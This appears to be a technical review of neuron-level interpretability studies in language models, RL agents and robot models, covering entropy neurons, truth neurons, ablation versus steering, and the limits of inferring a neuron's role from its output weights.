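Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested what neurons do at their usual activations, which fixing them at high values doesn't show. They picked six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. These neurons had large output weights, but their weights to tokens varied little after correcting for size. The researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation over 25,600 tokens of text and measured how much the model's error on the next token changed.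 They then repeated the ablation with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons, but they differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

Stolfo and colleagues also explain how a neuron with large output weights can have little direct effect on the logits. They split the unembedding matrix into 768 independent directions and measured how strongly the matrix passes each one on to the logits. It passes on almost nothing from about a dozen of them, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. They also found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B, where ablating the neurons changed the entropy but rarely the top token.

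One of the six neurons seems to hedge the model's predictions. It slightly increases the error when the model is right but prevents a very large error when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is greatest in repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens twice in a row. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average from the first pass, the entropy of the model's predictions during the second pass fell by up to 70%.

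They found another misleading kind of neuron in Pythia 410M. One such neuron moves the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens, even though its output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. This happens because the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies, and the neuron reduces that excess. The neuron's effect on the prediction therefore depends on the rest of the model as well as on its output weights.

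### Do entropy neurons change the answer?

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons affect which token a model chooses. They gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, recall "France" from its training, or give some other answer. In each model, they fixed the last layer's entropy neurons at their average activations, and did the same to 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. Phi-1.5, for example, had 12 entropy neurons among 8,192.

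They counted how often the answer moved between the three categories, and repeated the test with other replacement values. The table compares the results for the average and for a high value, which was either three standard deviations above the average or the highest value observed, whichever was lower. The percentile shows where the entropy neurons' effect ranks among the effects of the random sets.

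| Model | Changed at the average value | Percentile | Changed at the high value | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 98 | 7.8% | 99 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 1.5% | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 2.3% | 84 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 1.0% | 95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 99.5% | 99 |

The effects at the average value are tiny, as expected from a mechanism in which the neurons leave the order of the tokens mostly unchanged. Three of the five models reach at least the 98th percentile, so the neurons probably matter more than random ones in those models, but the results for Pythia and Mistral would not be significant at the 5% level. The 99.5% figure for Llama is hard to interpret because it counts any change of category, including a change to a wrong answer that isn't in the prompt. An intervention that disrupts the model would therefore also score high.

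Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, but their evidence is stronger for Llama than for Mistral. In Llama, setting these neurons to their average value turned 6.2% of the answers in the "other" category into copies, against 0.2% for random sets of neurons. In Mistral, it turned none of them into copies, against 0.3% for random sets. It did, however, increase copying among answers that Mistral had recalled from training.

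They also found that Llama's entropy neurons have smaller output weights than its other neurons, while GPT-2's have larger ones. They therefore had to stop using weight size to find entropy neurons.

### "True" and "false" neurons

Ahmad and colleagues' study of ablation doses contains the largest comparison of token lists with causal effects. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and kept the pairs that a model judged correctly. The outcome was the difference between the average logit of tokens like "true" and that of tokens like "false".

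They used the unembedding to find components whose most promoted or most suppressed tokens include words for truth or falsity in any language. Most of the components they tested were neurons, and the rest were similar units with fixed output weights, mainly in the attention layers. Such token lists are common, with 6,310 in Qwen2.5-7B alone.

Each component was tested by giving it the activation it had on the partner statement and measuring how much the margin in favour of the right answer fell. In each model, only one or two neurons, called the core, had a large and reliable effect in favour of the right answer. Llama's core is a single neuron that promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". Swapping its activation reduced the model's margin, summed over a true statement and its false partner, from 7.78 to 3.67, a fall of 52.7%. In the other three models, the margin fell by between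 53.9% and 56.6%.

Ahmad and colleagues describe these percentages as the core's share of the verdict, but this probably doubles the true share. Swapping every activation in the model would turn its response to a true statement into its response to a false one, so the margin would fall from 7.78 to −7.78, not to zero. That is a fall of 15.56. Swapping only the core lowered the margin by 4.11, which is 26% of that. This is still a remarkable amount for one neuron out of 458,752, but after the swap all four models still favoured the right answer on average.

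The other components had much smaller effects or worked against the right answer. These effects are hard to predict from the token lists, as five neurons from Qwen show. The last column gives each neuron's support for the right answer on true statements.

| Neuron | Promotes | Suppresses | Support for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, no. 9609 | "false" | "positive", "genuine" | +0.29 |
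| Layer 22, no. 4538 | "false" | "true" | −0.03 |
| Layer 27, no. 6739 | "none" | no clear words | 0.00 |
| Layer 27, no. 4228 | no clear words | "truly", "genuine" | −0.84 |
| Layer 27, no. 13033 | no clear words | "false" | −2.86 |

Two neurons that promote "false" have opposite effects, so a list of tokens isn't enough to tell whether a neuron helps. It also depends on when the neuron is active. A neuron that promotes "false" directly supports the right answer if it is more active on false statements, and opposes it if it is more active on true ones. Neuron 13033 suppresses "false", apparently most strongly when the statement is false. It resembles the neurons Gurnee and colleagues found that suppress years just before a year appears.

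One of Qwen's two core neurons, neuron 13149 in layer 22, promotes "true" and suppresses "false", so its token list is almost the reverse of neuron 4538's. Swapping both core neurons lowered the summed margin by 10.3, while swapping neuron 4538 raised it by about 0.06. An analyst with only the two token lists would have no reason to expect such different effects.

Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the core neurons because their activity separated true from false statements most sharply. The scan of the weights then found them again, among thousands of others, so the weights alone did not identify the core.

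### Opposition that is already there

Ahmad and colleagues then asked how the other components respond to the core. They set the core to a dose λ on the scale described earlier, where 1 leaves it alone, 0 removes its true-or-false signal and −1 reverses the signal. With the core held at that dose, they swapped a second component's activation in the same way as before and measured how much support it gave the right answer. For most components, the result was close to a straight line:

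E = own + γλ

E is the component's support for the right answer. The term "own" is the support it gives when the core carries no signal, and γ is the amount that depends on the core. For one neuron in Mistral, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40:

- With the core intact (λ = 1), E = −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, so the neuron works against the right answer.
- With the core's signal removed (λ = 0), E = −0.39, so it opposes the answer half as much.
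- With the signal reversed (λ = −1), E = −0.39 + 0.40 = 0.01, so it has almost no effect.

Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair by this ongoing opposition. An experimenter who saw only the ablation might conclude that the neuron had begun compensating once the core was removed.

Of 81 components after the core, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. It was negative in 52, which oppose the core's signal, and positive in 16, which pass it on. These proportions apply to components with clear token lists and may not hold for others. The straight line is only an approximation. Fitted at three doses, it explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two doses in between, depending on the model, but a curve fitted to the same three doses predicted the results at those two better.

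**A z-score tested by intervention.** Ahmad and colleagues also tried to predict γ from the weights, using a score much like the one at issue here. They measured how well the core's output weights line up with a later component's incoming weights, and converted the result to a z-score using 2,000 random units from the component's layer. The rank correlation between these z-scores and the size of γ was 0.55 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral, and 0.82 in both Qwen and Gemma.

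These correlations are strong for a score computed without running the model. However, they concern the link between two components, and the score ignores signs, so it doesn't distinguish a component that opposes the core from one that passes on its signal. The score also correlated equally well with the size of a component's ordinary effect on the verdict, so it may not specifically measure the link to the core.

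A z-score threshold would have worked less well than the ranking. Of the 18 components in Llama with a reliable γ, 6 have a z-score above 3. These include the two with the strongest links to the core, but the third strongest has a z-score of only 0.5. The component with the highest z-score, 7.0, has a γ less than a third as large as that of the most strongly linked component. Qwen's neuron 4538 has a z-score of 14 even though it can't receive a signal from either core neuron, because it is in the same layer as one and an earlier layer than the other.

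### Selecting neurons by gradient

A different way to choose neurons is to estimate the effect of each one on a particular choice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". With m for the margin between the two verbs, a neuron's score is

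score = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a is its activation on one sentence and a′ its activation on the other. The derivative ∂m/∂a, or gradient, is the rate at which the margin changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and the gradient is 0.4, its score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

In the last hidden layer of a plain policy network, the gradient of a margin with respect to a neuron's activity equals the neuron's weight difference. The score therefore extends weight times activity to earlier layers, where the gradient also reflects the neuron's influence through the rest of the model. To keep the estimate stable, Arora and colleagues calculate the gradients in a simplified copy of the model that treats some operations as fixed.

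They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs in the original model. In the first test, they fixed all the other neurons at their averages and measured how much of the margin remained. In the second, they ablated the chosen neurons instead. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200, the chosen neurons preserved nearly all of the margin, and the others alone preserved almost none. Some of this success was built into the method, as with other attribution scores, but it was not obvious that so few neurons would be enough.

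Arora and colleagues also tested single neurons, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They multiplied the activation of one high-scoring neuron by values from 0 to 2. For most questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital, such as Austin, to the state, such as Texas. This intervention is much gentler than clamping the activation at 145, because it scales the neuron's own activation.

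The method scores neurons for a specific choice, and a neuron that scores highly for one choice may be irrelevant to another. It can also miss entropy neurons, because the simplified copy treats the normalisation divisor as fixed. A neuron that affects the logits only by changing that divisor therefore gets a score near zero.

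## Tests on individual neurons in trained agents

Researchers have intervened on neurons in agents far less often than in language models. They have mostly chosen the neurons by what activates them and looked at the output weights afterwards, if at all.

| Network | How the researchers chose what to test | What they changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack and moon-landing agents | Neurons whose activity matches a description | The observation | The action |
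| Pong agent | The only active neurons in a layer | One neuron's activation | The score |
| Maze agent | Channels that visibly track the goal | The channels' activations | The action and the route |
| Sudoku solver | Neurons that respond when a cell has one possible digit | One or two neurons' activations | The placement's logit and probability |
| Maze agent without ReLUs | The strongest pattern in the weights for each action | All the other patterns | Mazes solved |
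| Robot models | Neurons whose output weights point to related words | The neurons' activations | The robot's movements |

### A moon lander's "left engine" neuron

Besides their blackjack player, Jiang and colleagues trained an agent for LunarLander, a physics game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and estimates the future reward of each action. They say neuron 5 contributes most to firing the left engine, but they don't report its output weights or explain how they measured its contribution.

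Neuron 5 responds mainly when the lander is to the right of the pad. When the lander was at a horizontal position of 0.27, the neuron's activation was 4.00 and the agent fired the left engine. When the researchers then moved the lander to −0.24, the neuron's summed input fell to −4.48, which switched it off, and the agent fired the main engine instead. They take this as confirmation that neuron 5 triggers the correction when the lander is to the right of the pad.

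This test has the same flaw as changing the blackjack hand, because moving the lander affects every neuron that responds to its position. They describe neuron 9 as active on the left side at lower altitudes, so the same move may have switched it on. An ablation that set only neuron 5 to zero and left the lander at 0.27 would show whether the choice depends on that neuron.

We can work out part of the answer for the blackjack agent from the published numbers. Jiang and colleagues tested three neurons by changing the agent's hand, and each time the neuron switched off and the agent changed its action. The last column shows each neuron's activation in the original hand multiplied by the difference between its two weights.

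| Neuron | Active when | Weight to stick | Weight to hit | Activation | Contribution to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | The player has 17 to 21 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 2.04 | 0.43 towards stick |
| 13 | The player has 6 to 10 | −0.81 | −0.35 | 2.04 | 0.94 towards hit |
| 17 | The dealer shows 7 to 10 | −0.20 | −0.08 | 1.07 | 0.13 towards hit |

Setting a neuron to zero would remove its contribution, and the choice would flip if that contribution were larger than the chosen action's lead over the other action. The paper doesn't give the leads, but they can be roughly estimated from the odds of blackjack because the agent plays almost optimally. A won hand is worth 1 point and a lost hand −1. In neuron 28's test, the player had 20 and the dealer showed a 9. Sticking usually wins from this position, while hitting loses on any card except an ace, so accurate estimates would put stick ahead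 by well over 1 point. Removing the neuron's contribution of 0.43 would probably not change the choice.

In neuron 13's test, the player had 6 against the same dealer's 9. The player usually loses with either action, and hit should lead by only a few tenths of a point, so removing the neuron's 0.94 would probably change the choice. Changing the hand gave the same result for both neurons, but ablating each one would probably give different results.

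Neuron 13 also shows how the shortcut can go wrong in a trained agent. It pushes the agent towards hitting more strongly than either of the other two neurons pushes towards its action, but its weight to "hit" is negative. It favours hitting only because it lowers the estimate for sticking more than the estimate for hitting, so a search for large positive weights to "hit" would miss it.

### A Pong neuron that barely separates the actions

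Scott Norton's *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* ablates a single neuron in agents that play Atari games from the screen. The agents' early layers have fixed random weights and turn the image into 3,136 numbers. These numbers go through two trained layers of 64 ReLU neurons and then to two separate outputs, the action logits and a value that estimates future reward.

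In one Pong agent, only three neurons in the first trained layer were active. Norton used the Fisher ratio to measure how well each one separates the actions. The ratio compares the differences between a neuron's average activations for different actions with its variation within each action. For two actions, the usual formula divides the squared difference between the averages by the sum of the variances. If a neuron's activation averages 10 for "up" and 6 for "down", with a variance of 8 for each, the ratio is (10 − 6)² / (8 + 8) = 1.

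| Neuron | Fisher ratio | Correlation with the value |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

On its own, neuron 54 carries almost no information about the action, yet ablating it cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. Norton's explanation is that neuron 54 encodes value, which the agent's three active neurons have to represent along with the action.

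This doesn't explain the lost points. The training method, PPO, uses the value output to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, but the agent doesn't use that output to choose actions during a game. If neuron 54 affected only the value output, ablating it would make the value estimates worse without changing the score. It must therefore also affect the action logits, through the second trained layer. Neuron 42's correlation is practically the same, so the correlations don't distinguish neuron 54 as a value neuron.

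A more likely explanation is that neuron 54 matters in combination with the other two, like the neuron in the earlier example that cancelled out the screen's brightness. If one neuron tracks the height of the ball and another the height of the paddle, the agent needs both to tell which is higher, even if it can't tell which way to move from the paddle's height alone. Neuron 54 might work like this, or it might supply a constant input that the second layer depends on. Fixing it at its average would help to distinguish these, because that removes its variation but keeps any constant input. Recording which choices flip would be more informative than recording the score. Norton doesn't report what happens when neurons 42 and 47 are ablated separately, so we can't say whether a loss of 12 points is large for this agent.

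Norton also removed all the active neurons in the layer at once, and every Pong agent fell to −21, the worst possible score. This was almost inevitable, because Norton counts a neuron as active if its average activation is above 0.01, and the layer passes on almost nothing without those neurons. In the ordinary agents, whose early layers also learned, all 64 neurons were active, so this ablation removed the whole layer.

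The same ablation is more revealing in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. One agent with four active neurons scored 22.0 before the ablation and 21.9 after it, so its score doesn't depend on those neurons. Another, with two active neurons, fell from 21.2 to 0. The first agent seems to have learned to press "up" on every frame, which earns about 65% of the best score without reacting to the traffic.

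One Freeway agent scored 21.1 with no active neurons in either layer, so its preference for "up" comes entirely from the biases. A z-score search would miss this cause and might still select a few neurons by their output weights to "up", although none of them was active. In Kundu's experiments, Claude recognised a different Freeway agent partly because every "up" action had a positive bias.

### Channels that track the cheese

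In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) directly measured flips in an agent's choice. The agent moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers looked through these channels and picked 11 whose positive activations followed the cheese's position.

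In each of 200 mazes, they looked at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. They replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze and checked whether the most likely action at that square changed. It changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

The two conditions differ in little except the position of the cheese. Both replace the same channels with activations that the network itself produced in a maze with different walls. The 29-percentage-point gap is therefore strong evidence that the channels influence the choice by carrying the cheese's position. The 11% suggests that they also carry something else, or that activations from another maze are sometimes incompatible with the rest of the network.

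The researchers also replaced random channels to find out whether any 11 would have the same effect. For this test, they measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 chosen channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the chosen channels had more effect when the position of the cheese varied than when it stayed the same. But they also had more effect than the random channels when the position stayed the same, so they may be more influential in general. All four figures are small, partly because the average includes many corridor squares where there is only one sensible way to go. Measuring flips at the decision squares for the random channels would have been a better control.

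The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), reports that setting all of channel 55 to zero reliably but only slightly weakened the mouse's attraction to the cheese. Steering the same channel had a much stronger effect. When the researchers set just one of its activations to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the matching part of the maze.

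The ablation suggests that channel 55 is one of several channels that guide the mouse, so the others can still guide it when channel 55 is off. The steering result alone could give the impression that channel 55 controls where the mouse goes. The steering value was also not a typical activation, and the researchers tuned it by hand on one maze until it worked well.

They measured the steering with a normalised path probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct route to the target. If a route has four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the result is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9)^(1/4) = 0.78. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. At 0.647 per step, the chance of following a 20-step route without a detour is about 1 in 6,000, but the mouse can take a detour and still arrive,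 so these averages are not success rates.

Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. The 11 channels are enough to influence the choice, but other parts of the network must also track the cheese, as Mini and colleagues conclude.

The maze agent looks for only one object, the cheese, which may be why some of its channels can be called "cheese channels". A later, smaller agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it could reach a gem. Its first layer had separate channels for some of the objects, but later layers combined their signals. In those layers, the same channels responded to all the keys, and only the level of activation differed between keys.

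When this agent could reach any object freely, it collected the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one later layer made it collect the green key first in 94% of trials. The overall level of activity in that layer affects which key the agent pursues, so it would make little sense to look for a "green key channel" there.

Adding 4.8 everywhere may push the network into states that never occur in play. A gentler test set the activations to zero, which is within their normal range, in the parts of the grid that matched three arms of a four-armed maze. The agent went down the remaining arm every time. A neuron's influence on this agent therefore depends on where in the maze it is active as well as how strongly.

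### A Sudoku cell as the control

The most precise test of single neurons comes from the Sudoku network in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. The network fills a board one placement at a time, and each of the 729 possible placements (nine digits in 81 cells) has its own logit, as an action would. It isn't an agent in the usual sense, though, because it learned from written solutions instead of rewards.

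Kniazev and Fijalkow chose neurons in the last layer by their activity. For each cell, they took a neuron's average activation when only one digit was possible there and subtracted its highest average for any other number of possible digits. If a neuron averages 4.0 with one possible digit, 0.3 with two and less with three or more, the gap is 3.7. A cutoff of 3.0 left 91 neurons. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one of these neurons and 10 had two.

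On average, one of these neurons has an output weight of 3.00 to each of the nine placements in its cell and close to zero to placements elsewhere. It therefore raises the scores of all nine together, which makes the network fill this cell rather than another but doesn't determine the digit. Before the last layer acts, the network already ranks the right digit first among the nine in 98.77% of cases.

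This neuron's weights for placing a 5 and a 7 in the top-left cell differ by close to zero, while its weights for the top-left cell and any other cell differ by about 3. Its label therefore depends on which placements the analyst compares. Someone who looked only at the weight to "5 in the top-left cell" might mistake it for a neuron for placing a 5.

The ablation described earlier is consistent with the weights. Fixing the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill lowered the right placement's logit by 11.4. The weight of 3.00 is the change in that logit per unit of activation, so a single neuron about 3.8 above its average would account for the whole drop. That is a plausible activation for neurons selected for a gap of at least 3.

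The control was another cell on the same board that also had only one possible digit. The logits for both placements came from the same run of the network, so they shared the same clues, history and ablation. If the ablation had damaged the network generally, or if normalisation had shrunk all the logits, the control's logit should have fallen too, but it rose by 0.66. A control on other boards would have been harder to interpret because those boards might have been easier. Ablating random neurons might have shown very little because those neurons could have been inactive at that moment.

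The second cell controls for general damage, but it doesn't show whether other neurons also support the first placement. Ablating random neurons with similar activity would help test that. It would also be good to ablate the second cell's neuron on the same boards and check that only the second placement loses.

A z-score could probably have found these neurons. If a neuron has a weight of 3.00 to nine placements and −0.03 to the other 720, each of the nine has a z-score of about 8.9 among the neuron's own weights. These neurons combine extreme output weights with matching activity and a large, specific effect, so they support the shortcut as well as any example from a trained network. But the researchers started from activity and only then looked at the weights. They don't report how many of the layer's other 3,365 neurons have equally extreme weights and no such effect.

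### Starting from the weights

Oozeer and colleagues went in the other direction with the maze agent they designed to be readable from its weights. In its last hidden layer, which multiplies sums instead of using ReLUs, each action's logit is a sum over patterns:

logit = λ₁(f₁ · x)² + λ₂(f₂ · x)² + …

Here x is the list of signals entering the layer, and each f is a pattern of length 1 with strength λ. The dot product f · x measures how well the signals match the pattern. Fixing each pattern's length at 1 removes the arbitrary scale that makes a ReLU neuron's weight hard to interpret.

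Researchers still need to look at activity with this method, because a pattern's contribution is its strength times the square of its match. A pattern with a strength of 5 and a match of 0.2 in some state contributes 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, while one with a strength of 1 and a match of 2 contributes 4. The strongest pattern for an action may therefore have little to do with a particular choice. And because the researchers split up each action's logit separately, a pattern could be strong for several actions at once and hardly affect the differences between their logits.

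The earlier result that the strongest pattern for each action is enough to solve nearly every maze comes from a test on 20 mazes, with a limit of 200 steps in each. Even a perfect score would leave the true success rate uncertain, since an agent that solves only 86% of mazes has about a 5% chance of solving all 20.

Even if these patterns are enough to produce the original agent's choices, they may not have caused them, because the deleted patterns, many of which had appreciable strength, may have had the same effect. To test this, someone could delete only the strongest pattern for an action and count how many choices change in recorded states. They could also keep the second-strongest pattern or a random one instead of the strongest, to see whether other patterns are enough too.

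*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) applied the token-list method to models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The researchers multiplied neurons' output weights by the model's token embeddings, grouped neurons whose top tokens had related meanings, such as speed or direction, and set those neurons' activations while the robot was working. This changed how the robot moved, in simulation and on a real robot arm, without further training.

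This test is more informative than most steering of neurons chosen by their output weights, because it could have failed. The weights guarantee that activating a "fast" neuron directly favours the word "fast", but not that the arm will speed up. The movement did change, which suggests that these models link the meanings of words to motion.

Häon and colleagues describe the directions they found as "causally linked to action selection". Steering supports this in the sense that the neurons can change the action, but it doesn't show whether they normally do. A robot might usually move fast because of its camera input, with the "fast" neurons barely active. To test this, researchers could ablate those neurons while the robot is moving fast without steering, and compare the effect with that of ablating other neurons with similar activity.

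*Not All Features Are Created Equal* examined three robot models and found that their internal activity distinguished instructions with 99.3% accuracy. Yet the robots did about as well with an empty instruction as with the right one, and seemed to rely almost entirely on what they saw. The scenes in those tests may have left little doubt about what to do, in which case the instruction could matter more in other scenes. Still, a neuron that represents part of an instruction may play no role in an ordinary movement, so its effect is worth checking.

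The token lists are also harder to trust in robot models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* points out that interpretability tools for language models assume properties such as a single unembedding matrix and one run of the network per output. Robot models lack two to six of these properties, depending on their design, but the tools still produce plausible numbers. Some robot models don't choose their movements from a vocabulary. For those, multiplying a neuron's output weights by the word embeddings gives a list of words, but nothing equivalent to a weight from the neuron to an action.

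### Repairing an agent without finding the fault

Kundu's repairs look like the strongest practical argument for working from weights, because Claude made them without recordings of either agent's activity. In addition to the MountainCar agent, Claude fixed a LunarLander agent that hovered instead of landing. After one round of edits, the agent landed successfully in 85.6% of 1,024 episodes, up from none.

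Kundu reports that every network Claude edited implements a textbook controller. In MountainCar, for instance, the standard solution is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving, so that it swings higher each time. Claude could have written this rule into the network without knowing why the old policy failed or which neurons were responsible. The faulty neurons can stay unchanged as long as the new weights outweigh the old ones.

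Claude also wrote policies starting from networks in which every weight was zero, and in four of five environments these beat PPO agents trained for 100,000 steps. Since those networks had no fault to find, the repairs show that Claude can turn a control rule into weights, but they are weak evidence that it can identify which of a trained agent's neurons caused an action.

Two AI systems fixed the same language model in different ways, which shows the gap more clearly. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often got stuck in loops when solving mathematics problems. In the study that Kundu set out to replicate, GPT-6 Astra traced the looping to one direction in the output of layers 15 and 19. Removing that direction raised the model's score on a standard test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

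Without changing that direction, Claude rescaled the normalisation before the output and adjusted the logits for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. With the same budget of 50 practice runs, the score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. Rescaling the normalisation alone, which makes the model's choice of words more random, gave a score between 20.9% and 22.1%.

Edits in two different places each stopped the looping. Either one was probably enough to break the loop, wherever it started, so the success of an edit doesn't identify the cause. The same may be true of the MountainCar agent. To find out which neurons had kept it from the flag, someone would have to change the failing network's neurons one at a time, in states where it pushed the wrong way, and see which changes reversed the push.
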